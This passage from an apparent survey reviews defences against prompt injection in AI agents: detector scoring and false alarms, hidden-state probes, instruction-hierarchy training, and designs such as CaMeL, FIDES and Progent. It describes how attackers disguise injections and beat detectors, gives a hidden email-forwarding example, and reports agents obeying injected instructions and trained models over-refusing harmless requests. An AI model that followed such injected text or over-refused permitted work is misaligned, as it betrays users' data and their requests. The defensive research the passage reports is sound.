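### How injection classifiers are trained and scored

Developers train a classifier on examples that people or other models have labelled as injections or harmless text. The classifier scores each new text and flags it if the score is above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more injections but also flags more harmless text. A useful test therefore measures both the detection rate (the share of injections caught) and the false-alarm rate (the share of harmless texts flagged). Instead of training a classifier, developers can ask a general-purpose language model to judge whether a text contains an injection.

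Abdelnabi and colleagues' competition is a demanding test because its 839 participants knew which defences they faced and could try as often as they liked. They made 461,640 submissions in two phases between December 2024 and April 2025. The organisers later ran each detector on all the attacks that had made the assistant call its email tool, and checked for false alarms on 1,000 real emails from the former energy company Enron.

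| Detector | Attacks caught, phase 1 | Attacks caught, phase 2 | False alarms on Enron emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60.4% | 42.5% | 0.0% |
| Internal signals of Phi-3 | 76.1% | 89.6% | 4.0% |
| Internal signals of Phi-4 | 88.1% | 99.8% | 5.7% |
| Language model as judge | 99.4% | 96.5% | 5.0% |

An updated text classifier did only slightly better than the first, catching 67.8% and 48.7%. The thresholds for the first three detectors may have differed between the attack and Enron tests, so each of those rows may combine results from different settings.

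Abdelnabi and colleagues think the text classifiers did badly because ordinary email contains many instructions that look much like attacks. The judge did better, but it costs more to run, and an attacker can try to inject instructions into it too. Teams that succeeded needed an average of 89 attempts to beat a text classifier and 506 to beat the judge.

Some participants disguised their attacks with altered characters or other languages, but the published rates don't separate these from plain attacks. In the first phase, the assistant called its email tool in about 19% of the submissions that a detector flagged, but in only 4% of those that went undetected. Part of this gap arises because participants also sent harmless text to probe the defences. Abdelnabi and colleagues still interpret the gap as evidence of a trade-off, because the changes that hide an attack from a detector can also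 make it less effective on the model.

Disguising an instruction can make it easier to detect. The Gemini researchers tested a filter that flags text a language model finds improbable. With the false-alarm rate set at 1%, it caught 75% of one set of attacks on Gemini 1.5 Flash that contained strings of random-looking tokens, but none of the attacks that read like normal sentences. A similar filter might flag a long encoded string in an email but would be unlikely to catch a polite request in Spanish.

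Disguises and adaptive attackers generally lower detection rates. The scanner for payment agents missed some encodings, and the original text classifier caught fewer attacks in the competition's second phase, when participants faced stronger defences. Combining detectors helps. Together they caught 99.8% of the first-phase attacks, and in the second phase nobody beat the full set of defences around GPT-4o-mini. But they also flagged 10% of the Enron emails.

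### Fifty thousand false alarms

When injections are rare, a false-alarm rate of 5% means that most flagged emails are harmless. Suppose one email in 10,000 contains an injection, and a company screens a million emails with the judge from the competition. The judge catches 99 of the 100 injections, but it also flags 5% of the 999,900 harmless emails, which is almost 50,000.

For a share of injections *r*, a detection rate *d* and a false-alarm rate *f*, the chance that a flagged email contains an injection is:

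P = *rd* / (*rd* + (1 − *r*)*f*)

Here that gives 0.0000994 / (0.0000994 + 0.049995), or about 0.2%. Someone reviewing the alarms would read roughly 500 harmless emails for each real attack, and would probably soon stop reading carefully.

The one-in-10,000 share is invented and may be too high. Khodayari and colleagues found injections on about eight web pages in a million, which would make the ratio of false to genuine alarms more than ten times worse. At one in 10,000, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01% for even half of the alarms to be genuine. A test on 1,000 emails can't confirm a rate that low. The text classifier raised no false alarms on the Enron emails, but that result is consistent with a true rate as high as 0.3%, or about 3,000 false alarms in a million emails.

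A classifier's training data can make false alarms much more common. One classifier in the Gemini tests raised false alarms on 82.1% of harmless cases with Gemini 1.5 Flash and 31.1% with Gemini 1.5 Pro. Its developers had trained it to recognise unsafe content, and the harmless emails in the test were spam, which probably looked similar.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the application does next. If it discards the whole document, the user loses the answer it contained. In *MINE* (2026), two defences kept attack success low by discarding whole documents, but the model then answered only 6.2% and 9.8% of questions correctly on one test. The study's own filter removes only the suspicious passage, so a false alarm does much less harm.

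Another of the Gemini classifiers receives the user's request and the agent's proposed action, but not the untrusted text, and checks whether the action fits the request. Disguising injected text therefore can't directly fool it. Adaptive attacks succeeded against it at most 3.0% of the time, the best result of the eight defences tested. But if the user asks the agent to forward work emails, the classifier may not detect that the agent has chosen the wrong address. The researchers also didn't measure how often it would block legitimate actions.

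### What a model's hidden states register

A language model internally represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers called hidden states. If the model has understood an encoded instruction, its hidden states might reflect this even though the original string looks meaningless to a filter. The second and third detectors in the competition table therefore compare a model's hidden states before and after it reads outside text, looking for signs that its task has changed.

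Dong, Liu and colleagues tested the idea on multi-step agents in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (August 2026). They used eight open models, ranging from Qwen3.5-2B (2 billion parameters) to Kimi-K3 (2.8 trillion). The agents worked on AgentDojo tasks in 92 settings, each combining a task environment, a system prompt and a type of attack.

Each time an agent was about to respond, the researchers recorded its hidden state just before it produced the first token. They labelled that moment as exposed if the latest tool output contained an injection, whether or not the agent went on to obey. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that multiplies each number *h* in the hidden state by a learned weight *w* and adds up the results:

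z = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

A higher *z* means that an injection is more likely by the probe's estimate. The researchers trained each probe on eight settings and tested it on 16 others, whose environments, system prompts and attacks were all absent from the training settings.

The probes scored between 0.934 and 0.979 on AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen exposed moment higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing would score 0.5. These figures are slightly inflated because the researchers chose each model's best layer using the same test settings. They also don't translate directly into a false-alarm rate. About a quarter of the test moments for one model, GLM-5.2, were exposed, while injections in ordinary email are far rarer.

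Some evidence suggests that the signal depends less on surface wording than a text classifier does. A probe trained on Qwen3-8B's hidden states in English scored 0.975 on the English benchmark and 0.940 on a Chinese version. A probe trained in Chinese scored 0.976 in Chinese and 0.953 in English. A text classifier that had learned only English phrases would have little basis for classifying Chinese text.

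The probes also performed well on injections that a language model had repeatedly rewritten until they worked, scoring 0.999 on Qwen3-8B and 0.992 on Gemma-4-31B. But the rewriting was meant to make the agent obey, not to evade the probes. An attacker who could see the probe's score would be a harder test.

None of the five stress tests that Dong and colleagues describe covers invisible characters or encodings, and I wouldn't assume that the Chinese result extends to those. Yu and colleagues, who also worked with a model's internal states, found that a defence built from ordinary tool outputs stopped most plain injections but few in Base64. A probe that reads the hidden state before the model's first token may also miss an instruction that the model decodes only later, in its reasoning or by running code. When code does the decoding, the plain text comes back as a new tool output, which the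 probe can check.

A model can also register an injection and still obey it. Dong and colleagues examined failures in 634 cases where the probe had detected exposure to an injection. In most, the model either never mentioned the risk in its reasoning or recognised it and followed the instruction anyway. The researchers therefore started the model's reasoning with a short reminder about injections whenever the probe's score was high.

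On some of the hardest AgentDojo settings, this cut attack success from 47.2% to 2.9% for Qwen3-8B and from 34.6% to 0.0% for Qwen3.5-27B. Adding the reminder at every step gave similar protection but interfered with ordinary tasks. Qwen3-8B completed 54.3% of them, compared with 69.1% when the probe controlled when the reminder was added and 65.6% with no defence.

Outside developers can't read the hidden states of closed models such as Claude or GPT. As a possible substitute, Dong and colleagues had Qwen3-8B read a record of another agent's work and used a probe to monitor Qwen's hidden states. This worked about as well as probing the other open models directly. With disguised text, however, this method could bring back the mismatch between filter and model, because a large agent may be able to decode an instruction that the small model can't.

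## Training models and limiting what agents may do

A classifier must detect an injection to stop it, but two other kinds of defence can work even if the disguised text goes undetected. Developers can train a model to ignore instructions in tool output however they are written, or restrict an agent's actions so that obeying a hostile instruction does little harm.

### Ranking the sources of instructions

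*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) argued that models were vulnerable because they often gave a stranger's text the same priority as the developer's. It proposed ranking instructions by source, with the system prompt first, the user next and tool output last. The model would follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it was consistent with the higher-ranked ones.

"The Instruction Hierarchy" trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to ignore every instruction in tool output. For web browsing, the paper used another model to write injections and placed them in search results. It then trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to give the same answer it would have given without the injections.

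The training data contained injections only in browsing results, but the model also became more resistant to injections in the output of other tools. Robustness to kinds of attack left out of training rose by up to 34%. Only describing the ranking in the system prompt worked much less well. On two tests with harmless requests built to resemble attacks, the trained model refused or ignored more of the requests. Wallace and colleagues expected powerful attacks still to succeed.

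OpenAI returned to the problem in March 2026. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the hierarchy as a series of restrictions on the model's response. Start with all possible responses, *B*₀. Each source *i*, from the highest rank to the lowest, allows a set of responses *C*ᵢ:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if at least one response remains; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

If a newsletter contains an instruction not to summarise anything, the mail assistant can't follow both it and the user's request, so the model ignores the newsletter. If the instruction is instead to write the summary and also forward an email, the assistant can do both, so the formula alone doesn't rule out the forwarding. For the model to refuse, someone with more authority must have forbidden forwarding, or the model must have learned to treat tool output as information only.

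OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) explains why the training is difficult. A model may fail because the task is too hard rather than because it obeyed the wrong source. A language model grading the answers can make mistakes. The trained model may also learn to refuse everything suspicious, which scores well but is useless in practice. The researchers therefore used simple tasks that a short program could grade, and included harmless requests that looked forbidden. During training, an attacking model wrote conflicting instructions and revised them based on whether they worked.

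Training GPT-5-Mini this way raised its average robustness on 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against adaptive human testers, robustness rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, so the failure rate fell by about two thirds, to almost 12%. Scores on science and mathematics questions barely changed. In ordinary chat, the model's win rate against the older model o1 fell from 71% to 66%.

Anthropic's recent results also show large improvements, but they reflect everything the company did to a model or product, not only training on the ranking of sources. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 test scenarios. Some browsing attacks on the same model succeeded without additional safeguards, so the software around the model probably contributed to that result.

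### Whether source training carries over to disguised text

Wallace and colleagues train models to respond as if an injected instruction were absent, whether it is written in Base64 or plain English. This training should therefore carry over to disguised text if the model learns to judge where an instruction comes from, but not if it only learns to recognise familiar attacks. Varying the training attacks makes such recognition less useful, which is one reason to have an attacking model keep revising them.

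There is some evidence that the training carries over. Guo and colleagues found that their model also became more robust to attacks held out from training, including text that posed as a system message. This result is directly relevant to disguises that imitate a trusted source, but they don't report separate results for invisible characters, encodings or a change of language. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that fixed obfuscation had almost no effect on either model, while adaptive attacks still sometimes worked. However, the study tested harmful requests from users, not injections.

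Ye and colleagues measured how far a model's internal state misidentified the source of injected text in 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data. Attacks succeeded about 2% of the time in the group with the least confusion and 70% in the group with the most. This is a correlation, but it fits their finding that a text's style can outweigh the label giving its source.

Stronger training on labels also makes labelling mistakes more serious. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) argues that once an application gives text a privileged label, the model's training increases that text's influence. This would help explain why every group-chat attack in LivePI worked, since the application had labelled strangers' messages as the user's. Even a model that ranks sources perfectly can obey an attacker if the application labels the attacker's text as the user's.

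### One email and three designs

Rules outside the model don't depend on how it interprets text. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls these system-level defences. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea behind them to computer security in the 1970s. One example is the reference monitor, a small, tamper-proof program that checks every attempted action against a policy. Under a rule from the same period, a program that has read untrusted data may not authorise a sensitive action.

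Suppose a user asks the mail assistant to summarise today's email and send the summary to their manager. The shop's newsletter contains a hidden instruction to forward a colleague's email to an outsider. In the worst case, the model that reads the newsletter decodes the instruction and tries to follow it.

CaMeL, a design from 2025, divides the work between two language models. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains that a privileged model sees the user's request and writes the plan, while a quarantined model reads untrusted data but has no tools. In the email example, the plan is to fetch the messages, have the quarantined model summarise them, and send the result to the manager. An ordinary program called an interpreter carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks every tool call against a policy.

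The hidden instruction reaches only the quarantined model, which can't forward anything. The instruction also can't add a step to the plan, because the privileged model never reads the newsletter.

FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, developed at Microsoft, attaches labels to data. One label records whether the data is trusted, and another records who may read it. If the assistant combines several texts, the result is untrusted if any of them was, and only people allowed to read all of them may read it. Suppose the user, the manager and the colleague may read one email, but only the user and the colleague may read another:

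{user, manager, colleague} ∩ {user, colleague} = {user, colleague}

FIDES would then refuse to send a summary of both emails to the manager, even with no attacker involved.

In a simple agent with these labels, reading the newsletter makes the rest of the conversation untrusted. The policy then blocks both the hostile forwarding and the message to the manager. FIDES avoids this by storing the emails in its memory and showing the planning model only a name for them. The planner uses an isolated model, which has no tools, to write the summary, then passes the summary to the messaging tool without reading it. The policy can require a trusted source for the choice of tool and recipient while allowing untrusted text in the message.

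*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) notes that CaMeL and FIDES both keep untrusted data out of the planner's context. But a FIDES planner may open the stored emails if a task requires it. The planner might then obey the hidden instruction, but its context would count as untrusted, so the policy would block the forwarding.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets the agent read everything but restricts its tool calls. A language model turns the user's request into a list of rules. Here, the rules might allow the agent to read today's email and send messages only to the manager. If the agent obeys the newsletter and tries to forward the colleague's email, no rule permits the call, so Progent blocks it and returns an error. The agent can then continue with the summary.

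| Design | What reads the newsletter | What stops the forwarding | What the instruction can still affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | A model without tools | The plan has no such step, and the interpreter checks each call | The summary |
| FIDES | Normally an isolated model without tools | The policy requires a trusted source for the action and recipient | The summary |
| Progent | The agent itself | No rule allows a message to that recipient | The summary and the agent's later requests |

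None of these checks needs to decode the newsletter. White text, Base64 and French all lead to the same forbidden action.

A disguised instruction can reach one part of Progent, the language model that updates its permission rules as the agent reads tool output. Progent needs these updates because some tasks require permissions that nobody could predict from the user's request. An injection could cause the model to propose a new permission, so a logic-checking program compares the old and new rules. It applies any update that only removes permissions and requires approval for any that adds them.

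### The cost in completed tasks

The designs did well in their developers' tests on AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated agent tasks. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no injection of the kinds it covers succeeded. CaMeL used almost three times as many tokens as the undefended agent.

Costa and colleagues report that FIDES stopped every injection in AgentDojo when they applied suitable policies. With the policies on, it completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner using GPT-4o, and 16% more using the reasoning model o1. With the policy checks off, FIDES completed 6.3% fewer tasks than the basic planner because of its extra machinery. Injections also got through, so the protection comes from the policy and not merely from storing text under another name.

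Shi and colleagues found that Progent reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% with GPT-4o, without a large drop in completed tasks. For this test, they automatically approved every new permission to simulate a careless user.

Results on other tasks are much less favourable. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) tested CaMeL against injections that tamper with the details of a user's task. About 1% to 2% of attacks succeeded, but agents completed only about 13% to 14% of their tasks, whether or not they were attacked. The researchers wrote their own policies, which required details such as a recipient or an amount to come from trusted fields. Different policies might let agents complete more tasks, but they could also let more attacks succeed.

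*INFUSE* adapted CaMeL's approach and Progent to coding agents that write shell commands, which are free-form instructions to an operating system. Neither adaptation measurably improved security, but a defence applied to the model itself did. Although the result covers only these adaptations, it is a reason for caution with coding agents, because a rule about who may receive an email is much easier to write than one that covers everything a shell command can do.

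### Testing Progent against an attacker who knows the defence

Narisetty and colleagues worried that most evidence for such designs came from fixed attacks, which had made earlier defences look much safer than they were. They compared CaMeL, FIDES, Progent and others on paper, but ran their experiment only on Progent.

They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, both as the agent and to write Progent's rules. They tested the first eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo environments and repeated the experiment three times. In their adaptive attack, they presented the harmful action as a routine part of the task, hoping the rule-writing model would permit it.

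| Environment | Attack success: no defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack | Tasks completed under attack: no defence | Progent, standard attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

The banking results are the best evidence for Progent, because attacks became much less successful while the agent completed as many tasks as before. In the Slack environment, Progent also blocked more than half of the work the agent would otherwise have completed, so some attacks may have failed only because the agent got less done. In the workspace environment, the small model ignored every injection even without a defence. Progent therefore had no successful attacks to prevent, and it roughly halved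 the number of tasks the agent completed.

Progent also needed about 15 times as many language-model calls per task. Shi and colleagues saw little loss of useful work with GPT-4o, so the losses here may come partly from using a small model to write the rules.

The adaptive attack did no better than the standard one on average, but it was a single handwritten template that nobody kept revising after it failed. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that making the instruction sound routine also made the agent less likely to carry it out. The low success rate may therefore be due as much to a weak attack as to Progent. The three runs gave similar results, but they reused the same few tasks, so results on other tasks could differ.

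### Two layers around OpenClaw

LivePI also introduces a defence for OpenClaw, the agent it tested with real email and chat accounts. A prompt-level layer searches incoming text for known patterns, such as claims of authority or orders to ignore earlier instructions. A policy-based layer checks each proposed tool call and allows it, blocks it or sends it to a person for review.

With both layers, the attack success rate against GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 27.2% to 0%. Zhao and colleagues didn't test either layer alone, so it's unclear which contributed more. The policy layer is more promising against disguised instructions, because an encoded sentence may match no text pattern but still lead to a recognisable attempt to send money. However, the policy layer also uses the text layer's findings, so it still partly depends on wording.

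Zhao and colleagues got the zero after adding seven rules tailored to this setting, covering cryptocurrency wallets, firewall changes, email and similar risks. The rules closely match the harms the attackers were trying to cause, and the team doesn't claim that they offer general protection. The team also counted an attack as stopped if the defence sent it to a person for review, so the zero depends on that person rejecting it.

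The defence rarely interrupted ordinary work. OpenClaw made 899 tool calls across 123 harmless tasks, and the defence sent eight for review and blocked one, so it interrupted at most nine tasks. Zhao and colleagues expect more interruptions in systems with more sensitive data or more rules. They don't report how many tasks the agent completed with and without the defence. A single blocked call might make no difference, or it might prevent the agent from finishing.

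### What a correct check can miss

An external check can work as designed and still enforce the wrong rule. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* points out that Progent's guarantees depend on whether its policies are correct and complete. Guarantees based on labels likewise depend on the labels being correct. Narisetty and colleagues warn that one version of FIDES treats unlabeled data as trusted. A user might also paste a stranger's text into a request, and the system would treat it as the user's own.

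Some harmful actions look the same as permitted ones, such as paying a bill on which an attacker has changed the account number. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that if an agent may send email, an injection can use a plausible message to leak private information. A rule that restricts the recipient or tracks where the message's contents came from can block some of these actions, but users often want to act on information in a stranger's document.

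In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list in an email from Alice. The list legitimately tells the agent to read other emails and post a summary to Slack. The agent couldn't do the task if it were forbidden to take any action the email suggests, but if it accepted every suggestion, Alice or anyone who had taken over her account could control it.

An injection can also do harm without triggering any forbidden action. In the email example, the hidden instruction might make the quarantined model leave out the colleague's deadline. CaMeL would then follow its plan and send the right manager an incomplete summary. CaMeL's goals explicitly exclude this kind of attack, according to Narisetty and colleagues, and Progent doesn't address it either. FIDES can limit an isolated model to a yes-or-no answer, which leaves little room for a hostile message, but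 a false "no" to the question "Is there a deadline today?" could still do harm.

Private information can also leak without a direct transfer. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can see which tools an agent calls may learn something about the data that influenced those calls. Preventing every such leak would make many useful agents impossible.

When a rule can't settle a case, developers often leave the decision to the user. This works if the user reads the request carefully. In Shi and colleagues' tests, the success rate of attacks against Progent fell to 0% when a person reviewed the initial rules and every new permission. Only 6% of rule updates added permissions, so the reviewer had far fewer decisions to make than if the agent had asked about every call.

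Ordinary users may be less careful. Costa et al. and Narisetty et al. both warn about approval fatigue, in which people get used to accepting requests without reading them, though neither team measured how often this happens. As with a classifier's alarms, almost every request will be harmless, so clicking "allow" will nearly always be right. A disguised instruction doesn't have to fool the user directly if the request it produces looks like all the others.

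The wording of an approval request also affects how well the user can judge the action. "Allow the assistant to send email?" gives the user almost nothing to judge, while "Send the colleague's email to this outside address?" describes the action clearly, even if the user can't see the instruction that caused it.

### Training or external limits

The argument for relying on training is that a model can consider what a fixed rule can't, such as whether an instruction fits the user's task. It can also ignore an instruction that would only distort a summary, and nobody has to write a policy for every new tool. *INFUSE* supports this argument with results from agents that write shell commands.

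Defenders of external limits reply that training makes a successful attack less likely but can't rule one out. Narisetty and colleagues cite tests of Claude Opus 4.5 in which the attacker's chance of success rose from 4.7% after one attempt to 33.6% after 10 and 63.0% after 100. VentureBeat reports that no attack on Opus 4.6 succeeded in a restricted coding environment, but in a graphical environment the attacker's chance of success was 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% after 200. Additional safeguards lowered the chance after 200 attempts only to 57.1%. According to The Decoder, OpenAI has also conceded that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

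Training has improved since those models, which weakens the case for limits that block useful work. If a new model rarely obeys injections, blocking half of that work prevents few additional attacks. A guarantee also covers only the actions that a policy describes. For example, a policy that controls where an agent sends a summary doesn't ensure that the summary is true.

Some limits add almost no overhead. Giving a mail summariser read-only access, for example, requires neither a second model nor repeated approval requests. When an agent must make payments or send private files, even a small failure rate can be unacceptable, so a stricter check may be justified even if the agent completes fewer tasks. The more an agent needs to act on strangers' requests, the less a simple rule can help and the more security depends on the model's judgement.

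Developers can combine model training with limits on what agents may do. In Shi and colleagues' tests, attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4 and 39.9% of the time against GPT-4o. Adding Progent's external limits lowered these rates to 0.5% and 1.0%, so the better-trained model with those limits did best.

However, the two protections may not fail independently. Progent let through about 2.5% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked on GPT-4o. If the same share had got through with Sonnet 4, its attack success rate would have been about 0.2%, rather than the actual 0.5%. Attacks that fool a well-trained model may tend to resemble the user's task, and so be more likely to involve actions the rules allow. But on AgentDojo's 629 attack cases, the difference between those rates is only about two successful attacks, which could easily be chance.
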